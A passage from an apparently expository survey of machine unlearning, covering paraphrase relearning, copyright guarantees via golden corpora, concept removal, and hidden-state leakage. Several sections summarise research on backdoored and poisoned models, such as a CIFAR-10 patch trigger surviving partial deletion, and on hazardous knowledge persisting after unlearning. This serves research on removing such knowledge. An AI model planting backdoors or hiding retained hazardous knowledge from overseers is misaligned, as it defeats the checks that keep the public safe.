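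The answers in a forget set often repeat a phrase such as "The full name of the author is", followed by a different name each time. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that unlearning can concentrate on this shared phrase instead of on the names. Later fine-tuning on harmless questions with the same structure restores the phrase and, with it, the names. The paper's remedy is to vary the wording of the forget set before unlearning.

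Li and colleagues instead use the model to help find the paraphrases. During unlearning, one version of their method samples the model's most confident answers and suppresses them along with the answer in the forget set. This gave more thorough forgetting than earlier methods on several benchmarks.

Varied wording in the original training data can also help. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on either one description of each fact or several paraphrases, and compared how well two methods removed the facts. Facts learned from several paraphrases were consistently easier to remove. This is surprising given the squeezing effect, since a model that knows many ways to state a fact should have more alternatives to fall back on. One possible explanation is that learning from paraphrases makes the model store the fact in a form that all the wordings share,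 so unlearning one wording affects the others.

If that explanation is right, the variety in the documents about Alice's surgery might make that fact easier to unlearn. But these experiments removed facts that the researchers had planted and knew about, while a developer may know of only a few of the documents about Alice.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's internal activity when a question resembles the forget set. On a model with one billion parameters, the method worked as well on reworded questions as on the original ones, but it was less effective when the steering was derived from a paraphrase of the forget set instead of the original text. That could matter to Alice if she can describe what others wrote about her but can't supply their exact words.

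Similar failures occur with images. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unseen Threat* that unlearned image classifiers may still recognise slightly altered versions of deleted images when a model retrained without those images does not. They prove that some of this *residual knowledge* is inevitable for high-dimensional data, and reduce it with extra training that penalises the model for recognising altered images.

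Reworded questions are an unusually clean test of unlearning in TOFU because each fact has a single source. In Alice's case, a correct answer to a reworded question would not prove that unlearning had failed, since a reference model retrained without her documents could learn the same fact from her friends' documents.

### A corpus with one item per work

The rules so far compare texts by their wording or content. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) instead considers where each text came from, which makes it possible to prove a guarantee that covers derived versions of a work. Because the paper concerns copyright, the guarantee protects a work's expression and not its underlying ideas.

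Cohen represents relationships between works as a directed graph. An arrow from one work to another means that the second *stems from* the first in the sense that matters for copyright. For example, a parody of an album cover stems from the cover. Every work also stems from itself. If two people independently write the same sentence, no arrow connects their texts.

A corpus is *golden* if it contains at most one item that stems from each copyrighted work. It may contain an album cover or one parody of that cover, but not both.

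Now take a golden corpus and remove everything that stems from a particular work c. This removes one item at most, so the new corpus is either identical to the old one or a neighbour of it, and example-level DP applies. Suppose somebody uses the model to write a story, with as many prompts as they like. Let P be the probability that the story is substantially similar to c, and let P₋c be the same probability with a model trained on the corpus without that item. Then

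P ≤ e^ε · P₋c + δ.

The model trained without c corresponds to a *clean room*, a legal term for a workplace where engineers design a product without access to the one they might otherwise copy. Cohen calls a user β-blameless if, for every choice of c, the probability that they would copy c, or any work from which nothing in the corpus stems, is at most β in the clean room. Let N be the number of copyrighted works from which something in the corpus stems. Adding the bounds for all N works, plus β for the works with no such item, gives Cohen's theorem. For a model trained with (ε, δ)-DP on a golden corpus, a β-blameless user copies some copyrighted work with probability at most

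(e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, the bound multiplies β by about 30 million. Cohen conjectures that a careful user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion. If δ is negligible, the bound is about 3% when β is one in a billion, but when β is one in a million it is above 100% and guarantees nothing. Cohen's example with the same ε and N gives a lower bound, apparently because it omits the factor e^ε.

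For a single work, the bound does not include the factor N, and it is about 1 in 7 million when β is one in a billion. Cohen also considers N far too pessimistic in practice, because someone who wants a realistic picture of a bird is in no danger of copying *The Cat in the Hat*.

An earlier definition tried to provide such protection without DP. In 2023, Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed *near access-freeness*, which compares a model's answers with those of a safe model that had no access to work c. A model satisfies it with parameter k if, for every prompt x and every answer y,

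p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_c(y | x).

This limits each answer separately, while differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the whole model. Cohen proves that this difference allows word-for-word copying in two ways.

The first proof concerns Vyas and colleagues' main method, whose k can differ between prompts. The method splits the corpus in half and trains a model on each half. For each answer, it takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, and it rescales the results to add up to 1. A work in only one half should then be an unlikely answer, because the other model was not trained on it.

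Cohen's counterexample uses a training procedure that also stores a table linking a description of each work's ideas to the work itself. Suppose a user enters the description of a work whose ideas are unique in the corpus. The model trained on the half containing that work returns it with certainty, so the smaller of the two models' probabilities is zero for every other answer. If the second model gives the work any nonzero probability, rescaling raises the work's probability to 1. The bound still holds, but for this prompt k is too large for the bound to provide any protection.

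In the second proof, k stays fixed and can be arbitrarily small. Each answer can still leak a little information about the corpus, and Cohen constructs a model from which a user who asks enough questions can recover the entire corpus with more than 99% probability. Both constructions are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still provide useful protection in many practical settings. DP with a golden corpus rules out such failures when the bound in the theorem is small enough, because the bound holds for any number of prompts.

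A golden corpus is much harder to create than a deduplicated one. Two items may both stem from a third work that is not in the corpus, so comparing their wording may not reveal the connection, and deciding whether one exists can require legal judgment. Cohen thinks a golden corpus of tens of thousands of items, which could be enough for fine-tuning, would be feasible but expensive. Cohen calls creating one for pretraining a large model "hopeless". If only some works break the rule, the guarantee still holds for the others. Cohen therefore suggests that the company offering the model should pay for an infringement whenever its corpus contained the copied work too many times.

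Even a perfect golden corpus would not protect Alice's privacy, because copyright does not cover facts. If all 40 authors described her surgery independently, the corpus could contain all 40 documents. To protect the fact, the graph would need an arrow from the surgery to every document that reveals it, including the 10 that only imply it. At most one of the 40 could then stay in the corpus. Copyright doesn't cover methods either, so a golden corpus could include dozens of papers that each explain the same step of the six-step process in different words.

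## Removing a whole concept

To remove Alice's surgery or the six-step process in every wording, a developer must define the unit of protection by content, so that it includes every document that conveys the information. Developers rarely have a complete list of these documents. They have a forget set that contains some of them, such as Alice's own 10 documents or the papers that a search found. Triantafillou and colleagues define unlearning for this situation, and they call the easier task of removing only the listed examples *untraining*.

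### Matching a model that never saw the concept

Let S be the forget set and S_full the full set. Both tasks start from the same model and the same S, but they aim at different reference models:

- Untraining succeeds if U(A(D), S, D) is indistinguishable from A(D∖S).
- Unlearning succeeds if U(A(D), S, D) is indistinguishable from A(D∖S_full).

In this narrower sense, unlearning means removing a concept. The algorithm receives only a few examples, S, and has to infer from them what else to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues compare this with the difference between training and learning. Training fits a model to a finite set of examples, but the model has learned something only if it also does well on new examples of the same kind.

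In the illustration with two circles and a star, the model can still recognise circles after untraining. After unlearning "being a circle or a star", it fails on every circle and star, including those outside the forget set, but still classifies other shapes correctly. If the forget set contains every example of the concept, untraining and unlearning are the same task.

How much untraining changes a model depends on how much the listed examples affected its predictions. The memorization score of an example is the probability that a model trained with it predicts it correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. A photograph of a cat labeled "chair" has a high score because hardly any model would call that cat a chair without training on it. One circle among many in the training data has a score near zero. If that circle also has little effect on the model's other predictions,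 the right way to untrain it is to leave the model unchanged.

If the developer trained the model with example-level DP, the existing model is already within the bound for any single example, so leaving it unchanged satisfies the definition of untraining that example. Unlearning the concept could still require a large change.

A forget set does not fully determine the concept to be removed, as Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge. Ten emails about Alice's surgery could be examples of her surgery, her health, Alice herself or hospital visits in general, and each of these concepts has a different full set of examples. An algorithm can also generalise further than intended. The researchers cite an experiment in which a model made to unlearn the steps for theft may also lose the steps for making a bomb, possibly because harmful answers have something in common inside the model. That extra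 loss is welcome if the target was harmful answers in general, but a side effect if it was only theft.

One objection to the new terms is that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". The reply is that nobody has defined those two terms precisely, and that it is unclear whether they describe the input or the result. Every method takes a list of data as input, and the result may be no change, the loss of one item or the loss of a concept.

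The other objection is that each paper can state which problem it studies. Triantafillou and colleagues think shared definitions would make results easier to compare. They mention the squeezing effect, in which a model trained with NPO stops giving one answer but still gives a paraphrase of it. They ask whether this is a failure if NPO is a method for untraining. On the TOFU benchmark it is a failure under either definition, because the forget set there is already the full set. The distinction would matter for a fact like Alice's surgery, which other documents also contain.

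This definition does not apply to every ability. An image model learns to detect edges from almost all its training images, so there is no natural subset to remove that would give a meaningful reference model. Alice's surgery has a clearly defined full set of 40 documents. The six-step process has six sets with unclear boundaries, and a general skill such as planning an experiment would be closer to edge detection.

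### Why privacy and hazard need different targets

Triantafillou and colleagues classify fulfilling a user's deletion request as untraining and removing dangerous knowledge as unlearning. The two goals set conflicting limits on what a model may learn from many documents.

DP allows a model to learn what many units have in common, such as the link between smoking and cancer. The more documents support a pattern, the less the guarantee restricts it. But in the six-step process, a step that 500 papers describe is at least as dangerous as one that a single paper describes, and the model has probably learned it better. A training method that works perfectly for privacy can therefore preserve the hazardous knowledge that the developer wants to remove.

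Where the knowledge came from matters for privacy, as with the insurer and the smoker, but not for hazard. A model that can explain the six-step process is equally dangerous whether it learned the steps from the deleted papers, learned them from papers the developer missed, or worked them out from what remains.

Hazard removal is easier in that it usually doesn't have to hide which documents were in the corpus. A membership test can instead help check whether the concept is gone. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if such a test detects documents about the concept from outside the forget set, the concept is probably still in the model.

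Alice's request does not fit either category well. Untraining is enough if the unit of protection is everything she wrote, but she needs concept removal if the unit is everything about her surgery.

### Other definitions of a removed concept

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, define removal by what happens to the corpus. Let p₁ be the distribution of the unwanted texts, p₂ the distribution of the texts to keep, and p the distribution of the edited corpus. They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), the average of log(q/p) over texts drawn from q. It is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows as texts that are typical of q become rarer under p. The edited corpus must satisfy

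KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε.

A large α means the corpus is far from the unwanted texts, and a small ε means it is close to the texts worth keeping. This ε is unrelated to the one in DP.

How much is lost through removal is easy to calculate if all three distributions are normal with the same standard deviation σ. The KL divergence between two such distributions with means μ and μ′ is (μ − μ′)²/(2σ²), so its square root is proportional to the distance between the means. K denotes KL(p₁‖p₂).

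1. The means of p₁ and p₂ are √K apart.
2. The removal condition requires p to be at least √α away from p₁.
3. If α is at most K, the developer can choose p = p₂, which costs nothing.
4. If α is larger than K, the closest permitted point to p₂ lies beyond it, on the side away from p₁. Its distance from p₂ is √α − √K.

The lowest possible cost is therefore

ε = (√α − √K)² for α ≥ K.

With K = 1, removal up to α = 1 requires no distance between the edited corpus and the texts worth keeping. Removal of α = 2.25 requires a distance of (1.5 − 1)² = 0.25, and α = 4 requires (2 − 1)² = 1, which is as far from the texts worth keeping as the unwanted texts were to begin with.

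Deleting the full set gives α = K, since only p₂ remains. This corresponds to the reference model in Triantafillou and colleagues' definition. Raising α above K requires distorting the corpus until it is less like the unwanted texts than a corpus that never contained them.

Editing the corpus has the advantage that the result applies to every model trained on it. Allouah and colleagues prove that the best predictor for the edited data has a loss on the unwanted data at least α − δ₁ above the lowest possible loss, where δ₁ measures how much the inputs alone differ. This guarantee can be weak. If the unwanted data differ mainly in which questions people ask and hardly in the correct answers, δ₁ is nearly as large as α, and the model may still answer those questions well.

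They also tested how many unwanted examples a developer has to delete. After each round of deletion, they trained a new classifier on the remaining data and measured how well it still recognised the unwanted category. The table shows the share of that category they had to delete to halve this score.

| Unwanted data | Random deletion | Best selective deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Comments with common profanities | 100% | 85% |
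| Spam text messages | 90% | 75% |
| Photographs of cats | 80% | 50% |

The comments made up 8.6% of the training corpus. The classifier's recall, the share of such comments it caught, stayed at about 0.88 until the researchers had deleted most of them from the corpus. Even the best method of choosing which comments to delete had a marked effect only once about 80% were gone. These are small classifiers rather than language models, but the results show that a small part of a category may be enough to teach it.

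Selective deletion starts with the examples that differ most from the texts worth keeping. In the theory for bell curves, ignoring constants, keeping a fraction r of the unwanted examples gives an ε proportional to r² after random deletion and r⁴ after selective deletion. Reaching ε = 1/16 therefore requires deleting 75% at random or 50% selectively. For the removal condition, the share to delete is 1 − √(1 − α) at random or 1 − (1 − α)^(1/4) selectively. One sentence of the preprint swaps these two formulas, but its summary table and theorems match the order given here.

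These savings depend on finding all the unwanted examples first, because the method ranks them before choosing which to delete. In the experiment with comments, the researchers avoided this difficulty by defining the category with a list of five words, but that would not work for Alice's surgery.

*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) does not use the corpus. It represents a model's knowledge as a graph of triplets, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). A concept is a node in this graph together with all its edges. If a prompt does not already contain a given triplet about the target, the prompt and the model's answer together must not contain it either. For example, the model fails if a user asks who defeated Voldemort and it answers "Harry Potter".

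Checking every possible prompt is impossible, so the test covers two cases. In *node unlearning*, the prompt gives facts about the target and the model must not name it. In *edge unlearning*, the prompt names the target and the model must not supply the facts. To find those facts, the method prompts the model to list triplets about the target, trains it to stop producing them, and then prompts it again. This could help Alice, who cannot know what 30 documents by other people contain. But it removes only what the model lists when prompted, and removing her whole node would also erase facts about her that she may not mind the model keeping. The definition also leaves procedural knowledge, such as the six-step process, for future work.

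This requirement is stricter than retraining in that even a lucky guess violates it, but weaker in that it applies only to the model's answers, so the knowledge can remain in the parameters.

*Linear concept erasure* works on a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. LEACE, a method published in 2023, edits these numbers so that no linear predictor, which can only add up weighted numbers, can recover the concept. A nonlinear predictor may still recover it. Suppose one of the numbers is +1 or −1 with equal probability in texts about the concept and 0 in all others. Its average is zero in both groups, so a linear predictor trained in the usual way gains nothing from it, but a predictor that squares the number can separate the two groups perfectly.

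In *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, Dine and Furon (2026) bound how far a classifier's predictions are from those of an ideal retrained model, averaged over all inputs. They state that this is not a privacy guarantee for single examples. An average is also a poor test for a rare hazard. If one question in a million concerns the six-step process, a model could answer it in full and the average would hardly change.

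| Definition | What the developer supplies | What it guarantees | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untraining | The examples to remove | Nearly the same model as retraining without those examples | Anyone, even with the parameters |
| Concept removal (Triantafillou and colleagues) | Representative examples | Nearly the same model as retraining without the full set | Anyone, even with the parameters |
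| Distributional unlearning (Allouah and colleagues) | Samples of unwanted and wanted texts | Higher average loss on unwanted data | Users of any model fitted to the edited corpus |
| Node in a knowledge graph (Yamashita and colleagues) | The name of a person, event or other entity | No answer adds a fact about the entity | People who can only send prompts |
| Linear concept erasure (LEACE) | Representations labelled by concept | No linear predictor recovers the concept | People limited to linear predictors |
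| Average closeness (Dine and Furon) | The examples to remove | Predictions close to the retrained model's on average | Users with typical inputs |

Triantafillou and colleagues define the strongest of these guarantees for a concept, but they present the definition as a sketch and give no algorithm that satisfies it.

### When the forget set is incomplete

The clearest evidence on incomplete forget sets comes from research on corrupted data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied cases where developers find only part of the data that an attacker has manipulated. In one experiment, the researchers added a small white patch to 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and labelled all 500 as the same class. A model trained on the resulting dataset learns a backdoor, meaning that it assigns any picture with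 the patch to that class.

The researchers then simulated finding between 10% and 100% of the altered images, deleted those and retrained from scratch. Retraining did not help at all until they had found at least 80%. With 70% found, the remaining 150 images, or 0.3% of the corpus, were enough to keep the backdoor working. The retrained model is therefore the wrong reference here, since an untraining algorithm that matched it perfectly would reproduce the backdoor. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also notes that naive retraining is no longer the gold standard in this setting, and that the task becomes harder as the known share of the manipulated data falls.

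One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), did much better than retraining. It shrinks the parameters that matter far more to the forget set than to the other data. SSD removed the backdoor using only 50 of the altered images (10%), but it lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images by about nine percentage points, from 90.5%.

Goel and colleagues tested another kind of corruption by swapping the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. Retraining improved steadily as they found more of the wrong labels, but SSD brought no improvement at any stage. This is probably because the model had not stored the swapped labels in a small group of parameters that SSD could shrink. For the backdoor, a few parameters were up to about 800 times as important to the forget set as to the other data, but no ratio reached 200 for the swapped labels.

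Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain such differences by how much the unwanted examples resemble each other, which they call *statistical regularity*. Random labelling errors are unrelated, so a mislabelled image that the developer misses affects little beyond itself. A backdoor is highly regular, so the model relearns the shared pattern from a few missed images and applies it to every picture with the patch. In their experiments, retraining with an incomplete forget set failed more suddenly when the corruption was more regular.

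The network will learn the pattern again from the remaining data, so their own method adds new neurons, directs the corruption into them during further training, and then switches them off. They report that it was the only method to perform well across low, medium and high regularity when 10% to 100% of the corrupted data had been found. All these tests used image classifiers.

Alice's surgery is probably a regular pattern in this sense, because many of the documents state the same fact. Papers on one step of the six-step process are regular too. A few papers missed during removal could restore that step, whereas a few missed phone numbers would reveal only those numbers.

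Real cases are harder than the comparison suggests, because Goel and colleagues chose their forget sets at random from all the corrupted images, as if the developer had carefully inspected a random sample of the corpus. A search for Alice's name and "surgery" would return a biased sample of the 40 documents, and an algorithm that generalises from it may miss the 10 that only imply the operation.

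Unlearning can fail even when more of the relevant documents are found. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested practical unlearning methods against several kinds of poisoned data in image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the poison's effects even with a relatively large amount of computation, and the researchers conclude that these methods currently offer limited benefit over retraining.

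### Knowledge left in the hidden states

A model can stop stating a fact that is still present in its internal activity. A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers. A final component, the decoder, converts the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that unlearning can stop the decoder from producing a fact without erasing anything from the hidden state.

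Their proof considers a direction v in the space of hidden states. If a shift along v raises every token's score by the same amount, the probabilities do not change, because they depend only on differences between scores. Let η be how far the decoder's response to v deviates from such a uniform rise. Let S be the sensitive content, R the hidden state, Z the next token and C the preceding text. Information about S lies along v, with an average position μ_S for each possible content and random noise of variance τ² around it. Under these assumptions,

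I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²) and I(S; Z | C) ≤ η² · Var(μ_S).

I stands for mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another, and N(μ_S) measures how widely the positions are spread. The decoder affects the limit on what the output reveals, through η, but not how much information the hidden state contains. If η = 0, the next token reveals nothing about the content, however much of it the hidden state contains.

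This proves only that such concealment is possible. To see whether it happens, Reisizadeh and colleagues took models that had gone through unlearning and trained a new decoder for each layer on 80% of the questions in the forget set, then tested the decoders on the other 20%. When questioned about the year a friend had hosted Elton John's stag party, the model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, which is wrong, but the new decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. The researchers also found similar leakage on TOFU, on news articles and on a benchmark of hazardous biology.

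Earlier research had tested the unlearning method RMU with linear probes and found little knowledge of hazardous biology in the model's hidden states. The new decoders, which could generate free text, recovered substantially more knowledge from models treated with RMU than from those treated with NPO or SimNPO. A guarantee against linear predictors would not have ruled out this leak either.

However, new decoders trained on 80% of the forget set may learn facts or patterns that help with the other 20%. The main comparison doesn't include a model retrained without the forget set, so it is unclear how much the decoders would have recovered from such a model.

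Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence that the knowledge survived. NPO reduced the model's score for reproducing the news articles from 56.3 to 0.3, but brief training on a small part of the forget set raised it to 41.5. With PARS, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, which trains the model to defeat the best decoders they can build, the score rose only to 26.8. On TOFU, though, PARS still had a leakage score of 73.7 when the researchers drew 64 answers per question, compared with 84.3 before unlearning.

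How much this matters depends on who has access to the model. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose parameters are public or attach a new decoder to it, but someone who can only send prompts to a chatbot cannot attach a decoder.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Knowing every example to remove doesn't guarantee success either. In class unlearning, a developer removes every image of one class, such as cats. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) shows that existing methods lower the probability of the forgotten class but don't account for how a model retrained without that class would distribute its predictions over the others. A model that has never trained on cats might label a cat as a dog much more often than as a truck. An attack that examines the probability of the most similar remaining class can therefore distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained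 one.

Similar concepts cause a deeper problem if a model represents them in the same way. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower limit on how much removing one concept, such as horses, damages others in image generators.

1. Record the model's internal activations at a chosen layer for all prompts that produce a horse. These activations form the region for horses. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of this region, slightly enlarged, that overlaps with the regions of other concepts, such as donkeys.
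2. Assume that shifting the activations by a distance d changes the probability of a horse in the picture by at most L·d.
3. Require that after removal no prompt produces a horse with a probability above ε. A prompt that almost always produced one must then shift by at least about (1 − ε)/L.
4. The overlapping part of the region shifts too, which affects prompts for other concepts. If γ is the permitted average shift for those prompts, then

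γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

If κ is above zero, perfect removal (ε = 0) and perfect preservation (γ = 0) are impossible together.

The proof assumes that every successful removal shifts the activations at the chosen layer. The researchers checked this for six methods, but a filter that blocks finished pictures of horses would leave the activations unchanged, so the bound does not apply to it. The fourth step also needs a regularity assumption, because κ is a share of the region for horses, while γ is an average over prompts for everything else. If most of those prompts concern bridges and teapots, the overlap with donkeys might affect only a tiny fraction of them. Finally, a shift in activations does not necessarily cause visible damage to a picture.

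Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, with five targets. They used prompts that named the target and indirect prompts, such as a jockey at a racetrack, which can produce a horse without mentioning one. The table gives average percentages for some of the methods.

| Method | Target absent after direct prompts | Target returns after indirect prompts | Similar concepts preserved |
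|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.0 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

No method both removed the target from more than 90% of the direct results and preserved more than 80% of the similar concepts. There is convincing evidence across these methods of a trade-off between removing a concept thoroughly and preserving similar ones.

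The evidence that overlap causes the damage is more mixed. With STEREO, the average shift for similar concepts rose from 75.9 for castles (estimated overlap κ = 0.27) to 257.0 for dogs (κ = 0.89). Solving the bound for L gave values between 0.0032 and 0.0035 for all five targets, as expected if the method operates close to the limit. But STEREO preserved only 32% of the concepts similar to castles despite the small overlap, so much of that damage may come from the method itself. Across five other targets and four methods, average preservation fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

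Overlap also depends on the model. For castles, the estimate was 0.27 in one version of Stable Diffusion and 0.72 in a larger one. The experiments cover ordinary objects in images, so they provide little direct evidence about text or hazardous knowledge. If language models behave similarly, removing a step of the six-step process would most damage the model's knowledge of the ordinary chemistry closest to that step.

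### Whether a concept can be a target at all

A more basic objection, from Bogen and colleagues, is that there is no obvious way to turn a request to remove a general idea, such as "how to synthesize a toxic molecule," into a task for an algorithm. Developers can remove specific pieces of data before training, but a general idea is a pattern the model forms from many different documents.

Their main example is Spiderman. Deleting every copyrighted image of the character that a developer can find still leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human form might work, but it would remove far more than intended. Drawing a line between these extremes involves difficult and perhaps arbitrary choices, and so does defining the reference model meant to measure success. A developer who filters documents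 before training has to draw the same line. Bogen and colleagues describe a real case, CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data contained no copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse but did contain personal photographs in which he appears.

Triantafillou and colleagues' definition answers part of this objection. It replaces the general idea with a set of documents, which gives researchers a precise target when they have planted the concept in the corpus themselves. It also works reasonably well for Alice, because people would mostly agree on which documents reveal her surgery. But for the six-step process, experts could disagree about whether hundreds of papers belong in the full set, and each choice of set would define a different reference model. The developer can use the definition to measure how closely an algorithm matches one of those models, but not to decide which model to choose.

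Filtering the model's answers avoids retraining the model, but the filter then has to contain the knowledge. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter can block pictures of Spiderman only if it can recognise him, which probably means training it on pictures of him. A developer who wanted to block the six-step process might likewise have to train the filter on some of the papers the model was supposed to forget.

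## Facts that can be worked out from what remains

Suppose a developer has deleted all 40 documents that mention or imply Alice's surgery. A colleague's email still says that she missed the first half of March, a neighbour's post says that she came home on crutches, and a third text mentions that she spent a night at a clinic whose website lists only knee operations. None of these texts was among the 40, because none reveals the surgery on its own, but someone who reads all three can make a very good guess that she had a knee operation.

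Aggregation means recovering a fact from several pieces, none of which states it alone. If a remaining document paraphrases the fact, a good enough search could find that document. A search for documents about Alice's surgery, however, would be unlikely to return the clinic's website. *MosaicLeaks* (2026), which studies AI agents that search the web, calls aggregation by an older name, the mosaic effect.

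### Breaking every chain

Suppose a developer wants a model to unlearn that Ann is Cara's mother. If the model still knows that Ann is Ben's mother and that Ben and Cara are full siblings, it can work out the removed fact again. The developer must therefore also remove one of those two facts, and there is no logical reason to prefer either.

Now add Eve, a third full sibling. The model also knows that Ann is Eve's mother and that Eve is a full sibling of both Ben and Cara. If each fact is a line between two people, anyone can work out that Ann is Cara's mother as long as some chain of lines leads from Ann to Cara. Four sets of deletions break every chain:

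- Ann–Ben and Ann–Eve
- Ben–Cara and Eve–Cara
- Ann–Ben, Ben–Eve and Eve–Cara
- Ann–Eve, Ben–Eve and Ben–Cara

All four sets are minimal, because putting back any one fact restores a chain. The first two are the smallest. One erases Ann's other children, and the other erases Cara's siblings. Deleting Ann–Ben and Eve–Cara is not enough, because it leaves the chain from Ann through Eve and Ben to Cara.

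Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turn this into a definition. Let K be the facts a model knows, R a set of rules for deducing facts from each other, and Ω(K, R) everything that follows from K under those rules. If an unlearning method removes the facts U, it has *deeply* unlearned a target fact t when

t ∉ Ω(K∖U, R).

If t itself is gone but still follows from the rest, the unlearning is superficial.

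A method gets two scores, recall and accuracy. Recall is |U ∩ U*| / |U*|, where U is the set of facts the method removed and U* is the minimal set that U covers best. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside U* that the model still knows. Suppose a method removes the target and Ann–Ben. The best-covered minimal set has three facts, including the target, so recall is two-thirds, but the target still follows from what the model knows about Eve. The target can be deduced at any recall below 1, because every deletion that prevents the deduction contains a whole minimal set.

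### What unlearning methods achieve

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules for deducing relationships. They fine-tuned four models on these facts and then tried to make them unlearn 55 relationships, one at a time. Unlearning one relationship could require removing more than ten facts, and for over half of the facts, their search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove.

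The table shows the accuracy that remained once a method reached a recall of at least 0.8. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the target until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters. Who's Harry Potter uses a similar copy to adjust next-token probabilities.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
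| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Even the best combination lost 23% of the other facts to remove one relationship, and a recall of 0.8 does not fully remove it. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, so the loss comes from removing the supporting facts as well. The damage was also uneven. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

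Two of the printed rules are slightly odd, since they would make a person's son-in-law or daughter-in-law their child. Strict rules are also a simplification, because real knowledge often supports a conclusion without proving it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore used a second language model as a judge instead. Their paper shares its main title, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, with the one by Reisizadeh and colleagues. They took 200 target facts per model from YAGO3-10, a database drawn largely from Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts and gave the judge those it confirmed with enough confidence. The judge rated from 0 to 5 how firmly it could infer the target from these facts alone. The final score is the average relative fall in this rating, so a fall from 5 to 4 counts as 0.2.

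In most settings, the score was at least 20% lower than in a test of the target fact alone, and in over half of them it was more than 30% lower. In one case, a model's answers had become uncertain about whether the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. They still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these two, although they only make it plausible.

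Some of the percentages exaggerate the problem because many methods had barely removed the target. For example, a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 counts as a 74% reduction. The best score on Llama 3 was 0.904, but the method that achieved it left only 17.5% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to limit that damage by choosing what to delete. Their method searches the model for chains of facts that support the target and gives each fact a weight equal to the model's confidence in it. It then finds the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain, known as a minimum cut. If the model had a confidence of 0.9 in each fact about Ann's motherhood and 0.6 in each sibling link, the minimum cut would remove Cara's two sibling links, for a total weight of 1.2 instead of 1.8. Confidence is a crude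 measure of the damage done by deleting a fact, since a model can have high confidence in facts that nobody needs.

The tests used 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels and two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. The results below are for NPO combined with ordinary training on facts to keep. In each pair, the first number measures how far the supporting chains had weakened (1 is best), and the second is the share of unchanged answers about neighbouring facts.

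| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.387 / 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.999 / 0.196 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.883 / 0.891 | 0.583 / 0.844 |

The minimum cut was clearly the best compromise on Qwen, but on Gemma it left many chains largely intact. Plain gradient ascent on all the supporting facts did even worse on Gemma, reducing its scores for neighbouring facts and general reasoning to zero. The minimum-cut method can also cut only the chains it finds. When the number of targets rose from 50 to 200, its average score on Qwen fell from 0.99 to 0.73, perhaps because the search missed more chains.

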